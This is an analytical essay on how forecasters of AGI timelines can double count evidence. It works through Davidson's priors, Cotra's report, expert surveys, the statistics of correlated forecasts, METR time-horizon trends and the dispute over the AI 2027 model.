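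She also shouldn't assume that the recent rate will continue until 2036. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending. Longer training runs account for about a third of the scaling since 2018. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, and runs longer than that make little economic sense. Compute growth could then slow unless developers compensate by using more chips.

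### Starting the count at brain-scale compute

Early AI researchers may have failed because their computers were too small. Davidson allows for this with a later start date. For the calendar-year and researcher-year versions, he tries 2000, roughly when $1 billion was first enough to buy 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. His colleague Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate is that this much computing power would match the brain on cognitive tasks. The later start removes 44 years of failures and raises the central forecast from 4.2% to 4.8% with calendar years, and from 8% to 10% with researcher-years.

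The effect is larger with compute trials because fast growth in compute had produced many failed trials, which a later start removes. In one version, the count starts when the largest training run reaches 10²¹ FLOP, enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks while its developers fix the bugs. The chance of AGI then reaches 50% at 10⁴¹ FLOP, an estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems throughout evolution. That is twenty factors of ten above the start, and GPT-3 was about 2.5 above it. If compute rises by another 3.3 factors of ten by 2036, the chance of AGI by then is 3.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%. If it rises by 6.3, the chance is 22%. The average is about 17%, compared with about 12% if the count starts in 1956 with the same first-trial probability.

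In this version, compute determines both when the trials begin and how quickly they accumulate. This is legitimate if the forecaster believes that AGI was impossible below some level of compute and also that each percentage increase above that level gives another chance, which doesn't follow from the first belief or imply it. She also has to choose a first-trial probability that describes the period after the threshold, as Davidson does here by spreading the first 50% over the range from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

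She would double count if she then argued that the long failure of AI means little because researchers lacked the hardware. The late start already accounts for this argument in full by raising the probability from 12% to 17%. Applying the same odds factor again would raise it to about 24%. The 15% central estimate for compute already includes part of this adjustment, because half its weight is on versions with a late start.

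Davidson declined to use a more extreme combination of assumptions, which gives a 30% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036. It starts the count at 10²¹ FLOP and gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 10²⁴ FLOP, about what a human brain performs by the age of thirty on Carlsmith's estimate. Both figures depend on the same estimate of the brain's computing power, and they differ by only a factor of 1,000. Davidson calls such confidence unreasonable for speculative hypotheses. He also points out that the two assumptions conflict, because someone who thinks AGI might need no more compute than a human lifetime of learning probably thinks it could run on much less compute than a brain uses, and so has no reason to start the count at brain scale.

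To use both together, a forecaster would need independent grounds for thinking that AGI becomes possible at 10²¹ FLOP and is likely soon after. Multiplying the same brain estimate first by two weeks and then by thirty years can't provide those grounds.

### Updating on Cotra's report

Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on when developers could afford to train transformative AI. Davidson suggests that readers who find it convincing should move their probabilities towards hers, which are slightly higher. But his compute trials already use her data on past computing prices, her projection of future prices, the high end of her spending forecast, and her estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP for evolution. Epoch AI adds in its summary of his report that he and Cotra both rely on the claim that training compute is a key driver of AI progress.

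The overlap makes the similarity between the two forecasts less reassuring. If computing becomes only ten times cheaper by 2036 instead of a hundred, the evolution-based forecasts fall from 13% and 22% to about 9% and 19%, and a forecast of when developers can afford a given training run moves later. Agreement between the two reports is therefore no evidence that the price projection is right. The same caution applies to Davidson's remark that the biological methods seem to make his findings more robust because they give results broadly similar to his first method, since all of these methods use the same prices and spending.

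Cotra's report includes an argument about how much compute a transformative system would need, which his first compute method lacks. A forecaster can legitimately update on that argument if she takes prices and spending as given and asks what the argument adds. Or she can start from the calendar-year or researcher-year version, which uses none of these figures, and treat Cotra's report as mostly new. If she keeps the evolution-based version in her prior, she should give little further weight to the evolutionary part of Cotra's argument.

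She could also give compute too much weight. Suppose she gives compute trials a third of the weight in her prior because she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that compute mainly drives progress. If she then moves halfway to Cotra's forecast, models driven by compute will have two thirds of the total weight, half from Cotra and a sixth from her prior. This is fine if Cotra's arguments persuaded her that compute matters more than she had thought. But if she moved only because consulting another report seemed sensible, she has doubled the weight on one assumption without any evidence for it.

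### Averaging the three definitions

Davidson gives each of the three trial definitions equal weight. He thinks the researcher-year and compute definitions use more information but rely on more speculative reasoning, and he judges that these considerations roughly cancel. The three estimates of 4.2%, 8% and 15% average about 9%, but Davidson arrives at 8% because he first lowers the compute estimate from 15% to 13% to allow for a stronger update from past failures.

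Averaging the three forecasts doesn't count any evidence twice, even though all three use the same history of failure and two use fast growth in inputs, because they are rival answers to what brings AGI closer. A forecaster who gives each one-third weight is unsure which is right, and her average can't be higher than the highest of the three.

Switching from calendar years to researcher-years multiplies the odds by about 2, and switching to compute multiplies them by about 4. A forecaster who treats these as two pieces of evidence and applies both to 4.2% gets 26%, well above any of the three forecasts. This would be a mistake because the researcher-year version attributes all progress in AI to the growth of research, while the compute version attributes all of it to the growth of compute, so multiplying the two effects counts the same progress twice.

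A forecaster may reasonably think that research labour and compute both matter. She then needs a single model containing both, which Davidson suggests as future work. A trial would be a 1% rise in a combined index, L^α × C^(1−α), where L is research labour, C is compute, and α, between 0 and 1, is the relative importance of labour. Because the exponents sum to 1, the logarithmic growth rate of the index is a weighted average of the rates for labour and compute. To set the first-trial probability, she would also have to estimate how fast the same index grew in the comparison fields, whose researchers were getting better computers too.

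## Expert optimism

Davidson's prior already depends on expert opinion. The reference class he finds most informative is "ambitious but feasible technology that a serious STEM field is explicitly trying to develop". It is easy to check that AGI is ambitious and that a field is working on it, but nobody can confirm that it is feasible until someone builds it. For feasibility, Davidson relies on the fact that experts regard AGI as feasible in principle. If a forecaster later raises her estimate because experts are optimistic about AGI, she counts part of that optimism twice.

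### The record of ambitious technologies

Davidson lists 11 examples of successful research efforts in this class, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out projects that failed or are still going, so it makes ambitious research look quicker and more likely to succeed than it is. Taken at face value, the median would give a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson says he tried to correct for this selection bias in his conservative estimate.

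| Estimate | First-trial probability | Chance of success it stands for | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 1/3000 | 3% within 100 years | 0.5% |
| Conservative | 1/300 | 25% within 100 years | 4.2% |
| Optimistic | 1/50 | 50% within 50 years | 12% |

The correction is large. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 20% chance of success within 75 years. Half of the listed successes took 75 years or less, so 1/300 is consistent with about 40% of such projects eventually succeeding. Davidson doesn't state a success rate, and a forecaster who wants to check his number could start by looking for one.

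The optimistic estimate of 1/50 can't come from the list, because it has AGI arriving sooner than the typical project that succeeded, so anyone who prefers it is relying on something else. Davidson's other reasons for expecting success are the experts' view on feasibility and the organisations already trying to build AGI. A forecaster who picks 1/50 for those reasons would double count them by raising the forecast for them again.

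### The chance that AGI is impossible

Expert opinion probably also influences the initial weight Davidson puts on AGI being impossible, which is 10% in his central estimate and 20% in his low one. He sets these weights by intuition, but the evidence he allows himself includes that most relevant experts think AGI is feasible, and 10% would be hard to defend if they didn't.

Using the opinion in both places isn't necessarily double counting. If 1/300 describes feasible projects, it is the chance of success given that AGI is possible, and the 10% deals with whether AGI is possible. The feasibility opinion is then accounted for in the weight. It isn't a reason to choose a higher first-trial probability as well, since every other project in the class was feasible too.

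The correction for selection bias may already allow for impossible goals, since some projects are missing from the list for that reason. If Davidson's move to 1/300 did allow for them, the further 10% deduction counts the same risk twice. The calendar-year forecast then falls from 4.2% to 3.7% when it should have stayed at 4.2%, which is a small error.

### From feasibility to dates

Davidson leaves AI researchers' beliefs about timelines out of his prior so that readers can add them afterwards. This is sensible, but those beliefs overlap with expert opinion on whether AGI is feasible. An expert who expects AGI by 2050 must also think it feasible, so a forecaster who has already used the opinion on feasibility counts it twice by adding the expert's date.

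In principle, the overlap is easy to remove. The date implies feasibility, so its likelihood ratio already covers both. Dividing that ratio by the one for feasibility alone gives the likelihood ratio for the date given feasibility.

Suppose a forecaster uses 1/300 and initially gives AGI a 20% chance of being impossible, which puts the probability of AGI by 2036 at 3.2%. If the experts convince her completely that AGI is possible, her probability rises to 4.2%, which multiplies her odds by 1.3. She then reads a survey whose dates are three times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as they are otherwise. Because she has already applied a factor of 1.3, only a factor of 2.3 is left, which raises her probability to 9%. Applying the full factor of 3 would raise it to 12%.

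The survey's dates add less if the forecaster began with more doubt that AGI was feasible. If she had started with even odds that AGI was impossible, the experts' view on feasibility would have raised her estimate from 1.9% to 4.2%, and the same survey should then raise it only to 5.5%. Few AI forecasters start out that sceptical. For most of them, learning that experts think AGI is possible is weak evidence about the next fifteen years, and most of the information in a survey's dates is new.

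The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) treats whether AGI will arrive and when as separate questions. It reports on a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then when this would happen if it did. AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

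The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' two answers gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, rather than the 50% a forecaster would get by ignoring the assumption. The remaining 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100 already includes the possibility that it never does, so the forecaster shouldn't also apply Davidson's 10% for impossibility to these figures.

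Davidson's central estimate for 2100 was 20%. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16. The definitions differ, but doubt about feasibility can't explain much of the gap, since being certain that AGI is possible would add only a few points to his 20%. The panel must be relying mostly on evidence that his prior excludes, most likely what AI systems have done.

Answers about dates are also sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) questioned 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would become fully automatable only by 2116. The two achievements are nearly the same, yet the dates are 69 years apart. A forecaster who quotes only one of these dates is treating the survey as much stronger evidence than it is.

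### What the experts have already seen

Respondents to a 2026 survey have used the same models and read the same benchmark results as the forecaster. If she raises her estimate for recent progress and then raises it again because experts expect AGI soon, she may be counting that progress twice, once directly and once through the experts' forecasts.

AI Impacts ran its expert surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*, and the 2023 questions were nearly identical to the earlier ones. Yet the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between. We can't tell from the survey whether these systems caused the change, but it is hard to think of another reason for so large a shift in about a year. Anyone who cites both the new systems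 and the shift as reasons for an earlier date is probably counting the same evidence twice.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel changed its estimates less. The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases reflect how the panel responded to nine months of AI news, so a forecaster who has already counted that news should not count them as further evidence.

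The same panel also forecast a measure of progress directly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates their *time horizon*. This is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened, the best time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

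Most of the panel had presumably answered by then, but only part of this is new evidence to add to their AGI forecasts. The experts already expected a figure of about this size during 2026, and their AGI dates presumably reflect that expectation. They didn't expect it by May, so a forecaster who starts from their dates should update only on its early arrival.

Suppose a forecaster starts with an 8% probability that AGI is near and thinks recent progress has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises her estimate to 21%. A survey full of early dates would also have a ratio of 3 if it were her only evidence. But the progress would probably have made experts optimistic whether or not AGI was near, so once she has counted it, the survey might be only 1.3 times as probable if AGI is near as if it isn't. The survey should then raise her estimate to 25%. If she used a ratio of 3 for the survey as well,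 she would count the progress twice and reach 44%.

The 1.3 is a guess, and the right value depends on what the experts know that she doesn't. Researchers at AI companies see unpublished results, and experienced researchers may judge published ones better than she can. A respondent who has read the same announcements as she has and thought about them less adds almost no new evidence.

### How much ten forecasters are worth

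Forecasts from experts who share information also overlap as evidence. Suppose ten experts each make a statement that has a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own. If their errors were independent, the ten statements together would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise a 10% prior to 99%.

Now suppose their errors are correlated. Treat each expert's opinion as a signal equal to the truth plus an error, with normally distributed errors of the same size, and let c be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the average of n signals is then (1 + (n − 1)c)/n times the variance of one signal. If the signals agree, together they are worth

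n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent signals. With ten experts and a correlation of 0.8, this is 10/8.2, or 1.22. The combined likelihood ratio is 2 to the power of 1.22, about 2.3, and the 10% prior becomes 21%. One expert alone would have taken it to 18%.

As n grows, the formula approaches 1/c, so with a correlation of 0.8, any number of experts counts as at most 1.25 independent ones. The table compares ten experts with a survey as large as the AI Impacts one, again starting from 10% and giving each expert a likelihood ratio of 2.

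| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 experts | Posterior | Worth of 2,778 experts | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99% | 2,778 | nearly 100% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 57% | 5.0 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 28% | 2.0 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 21% | 1.2 | 21% |

A large sample gives the forecaster an accurate measure of what AI researchers believe, but it can't correct a mistake they all make. Nobody can measure c for AGI forecasts until there are outcomes to compare them with. Still, c is unlikely to be near the top row's value for researchers who read the same papers and argue with the same colleagues.

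### Whether people allow for it

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people notice this kind of overlap when it is clearly visible. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers produced independent, unbiased estimates. In one task the true number was 10 and the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75.

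One group saw those four numbers. The other group saw the 12, followed by the average of 12 with each of the remaining estimates, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. The instructions explained exactly how the computers had produced these messages, and nobody could start without passing a quiz on it. Working back to the original four numbers takes only simple arithmetic, so both groups should have answered 7.75. Someone who simply averages the second set of messages gets 9.88, because the 12 is in all of them. The median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. (The truth was 10, so here the mistake happened to help. It hurts on average, and cost participants almost half of what they could typically earn for accuracy.)

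On a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it, Enke and Zimmermann found a median of 0.68 among participants with overlapping messages and 0.05 among the others. The two groups differed significantly in nine of ten such tasks. Few people corrected halfway, and most either worked out the original estimates or averaged the numbers they saw.

People make this mistake mainly because they don't notice the problem. Neither laziness nor difficult arithmetic seems to explain it. When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the payments, participants spent longer on the tasks but made the same mistake. The mistake disappeared when there were only two computers and two messages, and returned when participants received more messages, even though the calculations were no harder. It shrank considerably when the same people alternated between overlapping and independent messages,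 which drew their attention to the difference.

One follow-up closely resembles the situation of someone reading AI forecasts. A German research institute had contributed to a joint forecast of economic growth and published a different forecast of its own. Participants who read real newspaper reports of both forecasts again tended to give too much weight to the institute, the source they shared. An AI forecaster has a harder task than any of these participants because she may be reading dozens of predictions without a diagram of who influenced whom. But she may also be more skilled, and participants with higher grades and test scores made the mistake less.

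### Separating shared from private information

Discounting a group of experts for correlation avoids overconfidence, but it also discards what each of them knows separately. In Palley and Soll's model (*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, 2019), n forecasters have all seen the same m observations, and each has also seen l private ones. The best estimate counts each observation once, for a total of m + nl.

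If m is 8 and l is 2, each forecaster has ten observations, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.8, as in the example above. Ten forecasters have 28 different observations between them, as many as 2.8 independent forecasters would have. But averaging their forecasts puts 80% of the weight on the eight shared observations, so the result is only as accurate as a forecast based on 12.2 independent observations, or 1.22 forecasters' worth, and more than half the information is lost. If the private and shared observations pointed equally strongly towards AGI, using all 28 would raise the 10% prior to 44% instead of 21%.

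A forecaster who has already built the eight shared observations into her prior has only the 20 private ones left to add. To add them, she must work out how far each expert's estimate differs from what the public evidence alone would suggest. If she instead moves her estimate towards the experts' average, she counts the shared observations again.

Palley and Soll propose asking respondents for their own forecast and their guess at the average forecast of everyone else. Someone with private information expects the others, who lack it, to stay closer to what everybody knows. The average guess should therefore be closer to the shared information than the average forecast is. The simplest version of their method, the minimal pivot, moves the average forecast further from the average guess by the size of the gap between them. If experts on average gave AGI a 30% chance by some date and guessed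 that their colleagues would say 25%, the pivoted forecast would be 35%.

They tested the method on biased coins, where they could control what people knew. Everyone saw a shared set of flips, some or all participants also saw private ones, and everyone estimated the chance of heads. In a comparison that includes these data (Rilling 2024, *Neutral Pivoting*), the minimal pivot cut the typical error of the simple average by 29% when everyone had private flips and by 16% when only some did. On another of their tasks, guessing grocery prices from pictures, it cut the error by about 7%. Rilling's own version moves the average twice as far as the minimal pivot and did better in most of the twelve datasets he examined.

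The improvement was only 8%, and not statistically significant, when the better-informed participants had all seen the same extra flips. This may be the closest match to AI, where people with inside information often work at the same few companies and know the same unpublished results. Palley and Soll also found that the pivot helped least for coins that nearly always landed on one side, because participants' forecasts leaned towards 50%. Participants probably leaned that way because they expected coins to be fair. Forecasts of whether AGI will arrive within a few years may have a similar problem if the right probability is close to 0% or 100%.

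The pivot method needs respondents' guesses about one another's answers, as well as the averages that AI surveys report. In its AGI question, the Forecasting Research Institute asks panelists whether most of their colleagues will eventually agree that AGI exists. To apply the pivot, it would also have to ask what dates they expect their colleagues to give.

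## Recent progress in trend extrapolations

A forecaster can also take her prior from AI's recent history, by fitting a line to past progress and extending it. This is still a historical prior, because it assumes that the coming years will resemble a chosen set of past years, its reference class. If she picks the most recent years because progress sped up in them, her prior already includes the speed-up.

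### Choosing the window

Forecasters often extend METR's series of time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, draws on more than a hundred software tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on where the fit begins. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives these figures for horizons at a 50% success rate:

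| Models included | Doubling time, old task suite | Doubling time, new task suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

On the new suite, progress since 2024 looks more than twice as fast as progress since 2019. Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR revised its suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A forecaster would therefore be mistaken to treat the drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days as new evidence that AI has sped up, because the drop reflects a change in how METR measures AI.

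The figures are also less precise than they look. The 95% interval for the 130.8-day estimate runs from 107 to 161 days, and METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. A lead researcher on the project, writing for METR (2026), complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% cut removes only about a third of a doubling, so it can't change the trend much. Dror Poleg's chart of METR's results up to April 2026 puts the doubling time at about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. The 88.6-day figure predates the correction and is probably slightly too short, but the choice of window affects the estimated doubling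 time far more.

### Ten doublings

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in the January table, at 320 minutes. Ten doublings would multiply that by 1,024, to almost three years of full-time human work. How long they would take depends on how long the first doubling takes and on whether the forecaster assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If so, all ten take about 6.5 times as long as the first (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹).

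| First doubling | All doublings equally long | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 5.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 88.6 days | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |

Suppose a forecaster notices that horizons have doubled faster since 2024, and uses the recent rate. She then reasons that doublings will probably keep getting shorter, and adds the 10% assumption. Using the same observation twice has shortened her forecast from 5.4 years to 1.6.

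The 1.6-year estimate may still be right. If each doubling has been 10% shorter than the last all along, the long-run average is out of date. Twelve past doublings averaging 196.5 days would have started at 329 days, and the next would take 93 days. Ten more doublings would then take 1.7 years, even without a separate look at the recent window. The 3.5-year estimate is harder to defend because it assumes that the shortening starts only now, from a rate averaged over the whole past.

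Double counting makes a forecaster too confident in the fastest forecast. The speed-up could be a temporary burst, after which the long-run rate returns (a forecast of 5.4 years), a step up to a faster but steady rate (2.4 years), or part of a continuing acceleration (1.6 years). Suppose she initially gives these explanations probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. If she thinks the speed-up was six times as probable under either a faster rate or a continuing acceleration as under the long-run trend with an occasional burst, her probabilities should become 20%, 40% and 40%, for an average forecast of 2.7 years.

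If she instead adopts the recent rate because of the speed-up, she has ruled out the temporary burst, and the other two explanations are equally likely. If she then applies the factor of six again in favour of acceleration, she becomes 86% confident in it and her average falls to 1.7 years. But a steady faster rate predicted the speed-up just as well, so she had no reason to prefer acceleration.

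### The AI 2027 dispute

This question was central to a public argument in 2025. That April the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group also published an accompanying model of when an AI company would develop a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

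One version of the model extended METR's trend, starting from a 15-minute horizon at an 80% success rate and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. It gave 45% weight to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. It also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave median estimates that this would multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by about 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once the superhuman coder arrived.

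The write-up gave several reasons to expect doubling times to shorten. One was that METR had found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024–2025, compared with seven months since 2019.

A critic objected in an online discussion that the model had two sources of acceleration but only one observed speed-up to support them. He thought a forecaster might defend either source on such thin evidence, but didn't see how anyone could defend both. The model assumed that research was speeding up, but he cited data, from a source the forecasters had used, indicating that research progress was constant in absolute terms and falling as a share of all AI progress. If research was speeding up, he argued, that alone would explain METR's result, so using the same result to justify shorter doublings was double counting. He added that these two assumptions almost entirely determined the forecast, and that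 the forecasters should have said so prominently.

Lifland replied that he didn't see why the model should ignore the help AI systems would give researchers on the way to a superhuman coder. He called this "clearly a separate dynamic" from a trend that might accelerate even without such help, and said there was already some evidence for that kind of acceleration.

Both arguments have merit, because two distinct causes can still be alternative explanations of the same evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of two causes, AI-assisted research and naturally shortening doublings, and treats them as independent. She thinks a speed-up like METR's has an 80% chance of appearing if either or both are at work, and a 10% chance otherwise. Seeing the speed-up should raise the probability of each cause from 30% to 53%. But if she then becomes certain that AI assistance is at work,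 the probability of shortening doublings falls back to 30%, because AI assistance is enough to explain the speed-up. The chance that both are at work is 16%. Multiplying the two 53% figures would wrongly give 28%, because it treats one speed-up as separate evidence for each cause.

If the first cause is too weak to explain the whole acceleration, the second still has some support. The size of the assumed research boost is therefore crucial, and the published model used the wrong value.

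The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, found the error by running the model backwards. The model implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. A 66% boost would by itself shorten a seven-month doubling time to 4.2 months, which is most of the speed-up METR had reported. The double-counting criticism was therefore largely right about the published code.

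In their response later that year, the AI Futures forecasters traced the problem to a bug. In the corrected version, AI assistance makes progress at most 10% faster than with no assistance, which shortens a seven-month doubling time only to about 6.4 months, so most of the acceleration still needs another explanation. Fixing this bug alone made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. With all the changes prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the group's own, Lifland's median in this version moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

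Shortening doubling times are only one possible explanation for the rest of the acceleration. Titotal pointed out that the recent data could equally reflect a one-time boost or a new steady rate, and fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's points about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a later reanalysis, makes the same point. If several curves predicted the data about equally well, the data give little reason to favour one of them.

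Titotal also noticed that the model's "exponential" version was faster than exponential, because it included the research boost. The obvious argument for an accelerating trend is that AI will help build better AI. The forecasters couldn't use this argument to justify the 10% shortening, because they had already modelled that effect separately.

By December 2025 the forecasters agreed that the recent speed-up was not strong evidence for an accelerating trend. They said they relied more on two conceptual arguments, and would now put more than 45% on faster-than-exponential growth:

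- An AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of compute, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.
- Long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should therefore be easier than going from one minute to two, which depends more on specialised knowledge.

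Neither argument uses METR's speed-up, so neither counts it twice. But both are weak guides to the next few years. The forecasters accept that growth could stay close to exponential until AI has nearly reached an infinite horizon, though they think this is unlikely. Titotal doubted that longer tasks get easier for language models at all, because they learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

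A model may include both causes, as Lifland argued, but the critic correctly noted that the April write-up had not divided the evidence between them. A forecaster who wants both should fit them to the data together, so that whatever AI assistance explains is not also counted as evidence for shorter doublings.

### Compute and coding help already in the trend

METR measured its trends while training compute was growing roughly fivefold a year, so extrapolating them already assumes that compute will keep growing at about that rate. As with g_exp in Davidson's model, forecasters should adjust the extrapolation only if they expect growth to differ from that rate.

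Growth in time horizons may well fall below its recent trend, because developers can't keep lengthening their training runs, which accounts for about a third of recent growth in compute. If compute drives half of the growth in time horizons and better algorithms drive the other half, losing the contribution from longer runs would cut the growth rate by a sixth and lengthen the doubling time from 131 days to 157. Ten doublings would then take 4.3 years instead of 3.6. The even split is only an assumption, and the delay would be longer if algorithmic research also slowed for lack of compute to run experiments.

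The trend since 2024 partly reflects the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning during that period, in which a model learns by trial and error on scored tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, expects progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Until then, developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning faster than their total budgets. The 88.6-day rate already includes the effect of this expansion, so a forecaster who uses that rate and also adds the expansion as a reason for faster progress would count it twice. If she accepts that the expansion is temporary, she should return to a slower rate after a year or two. Although the commentary expects this slowdown, it still takes the current rate to suggest a median of three years to AGI.

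AI assistance with coding was also present while METR collected its data, though on a much smaller scale. The AI Futures forecasters twice found that they had mishandled it in their own models. Their original model multiplied the 2024 rate of progress by 1.1 to account for AI assistance. They later estimated that AI tools were already speeding up research by a factor of 1.03 to 1.08 during 2024. The increase since then was therefore only 2% to 7%, and the model counted the rest of the boost twice.

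The other, subtler case was in their later model, which compared underlying progress with time horizons in recent data to estimate how much progress it takes to lengthen the horizon. It approximated underlying progress by what human researchers would have achieved without AI. This approximation was close while AI tools contributed little, but as their contribution grew, the model increasingly underestimated how much progress a given horizon gain required. The forecast then included AI's contribution, so the predicted horizons grew too fast. The group corrected this in its mid-2026 update.

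### Three anchors for one forecast

In that update, the group also relied less on time horizons. The group forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody knows what time horizon this requires, or whether any finite one would be enough, so the group added two other ways of estimating how capable the system must be.

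They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In a simple version, uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate, which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated at once every five months. He also estimated that uplift was 2 at the time and that the automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

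Revenue is the other new anchor. The forecasters relate the leading developer's annualised revenue to a general index of AI capability and guess how much revenue a company with an automated coder would have. So far, revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index.

Each forecaster takes a weighted mixture of the results from the three anchors. This doesn't double count evidence, for the same reason that averaging Davidson's three trial definitions doesn't. The risk comes from then treating agreement between the anchors as further evidence. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same answer "independently", and became somewhat more confident as a result.

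The methods are only partly independent. All three use the same model of future compute and research progress, so an error in it would move all three dates together. Better coding ability also lengthens time horizons, raises uplift and attracts paying customers, so a series of strong coding models would improve all three trends. The same person also guessed the inputs to all three methods. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, though Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift figures. If the errors of the three methods had a correlation of 0.8, the methods would together provide only as much evidence as 1.15 independent ones.

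Agreement between the methods provides some evidence about how capable an automated coder has to be, which is where they differ, but little about whether compute will keep growing as their shared model assumes. Kokotajlo also moved his date one month earlier because progress has been running at about 75% of the speed in AI 2027, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. But coding uplift is one of the measures behind that comparison, so this adjustment overlaps with the uplift anchor too.

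His colleague Brendan Halstead handled a similar overlap more carefully. He worried that AI systems' poor judgment and unreliability might delay the automated coder. But he noted that these problems should already be "priced into" the uplift trend, since they have held uplift down so far. He would expect a further delay only if judgment and reliability improve more slowly than technical skill and become a tighter bottleneck than before.

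### Updating on surprise

A forecaster who extends a trend has predicted further progress, so she has little reason to change her mind when that progress arrives. She should update on the difference between the results and her forecast.

Epoch AI's review of an AI Digest survey compares 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. Most respondents who worked or studied in AI were fairly junior, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The table gives five benchmarks and one measure of revenue, with scores in parentheses where OpenAI's o3 model had greatly raised the starting point.

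| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 55% (72%) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

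The best FrontierMath score rose twentyfold from its initial value, to almost exactly what the median respondent had expected. That respondent's AGI forecast presumably already allowed for the rise, so moving the forecast earlier because of it would count the same progress twice. The result still provides some information because it rules out both a stall and a much larger leap, but these move the forecast in opposite directions.

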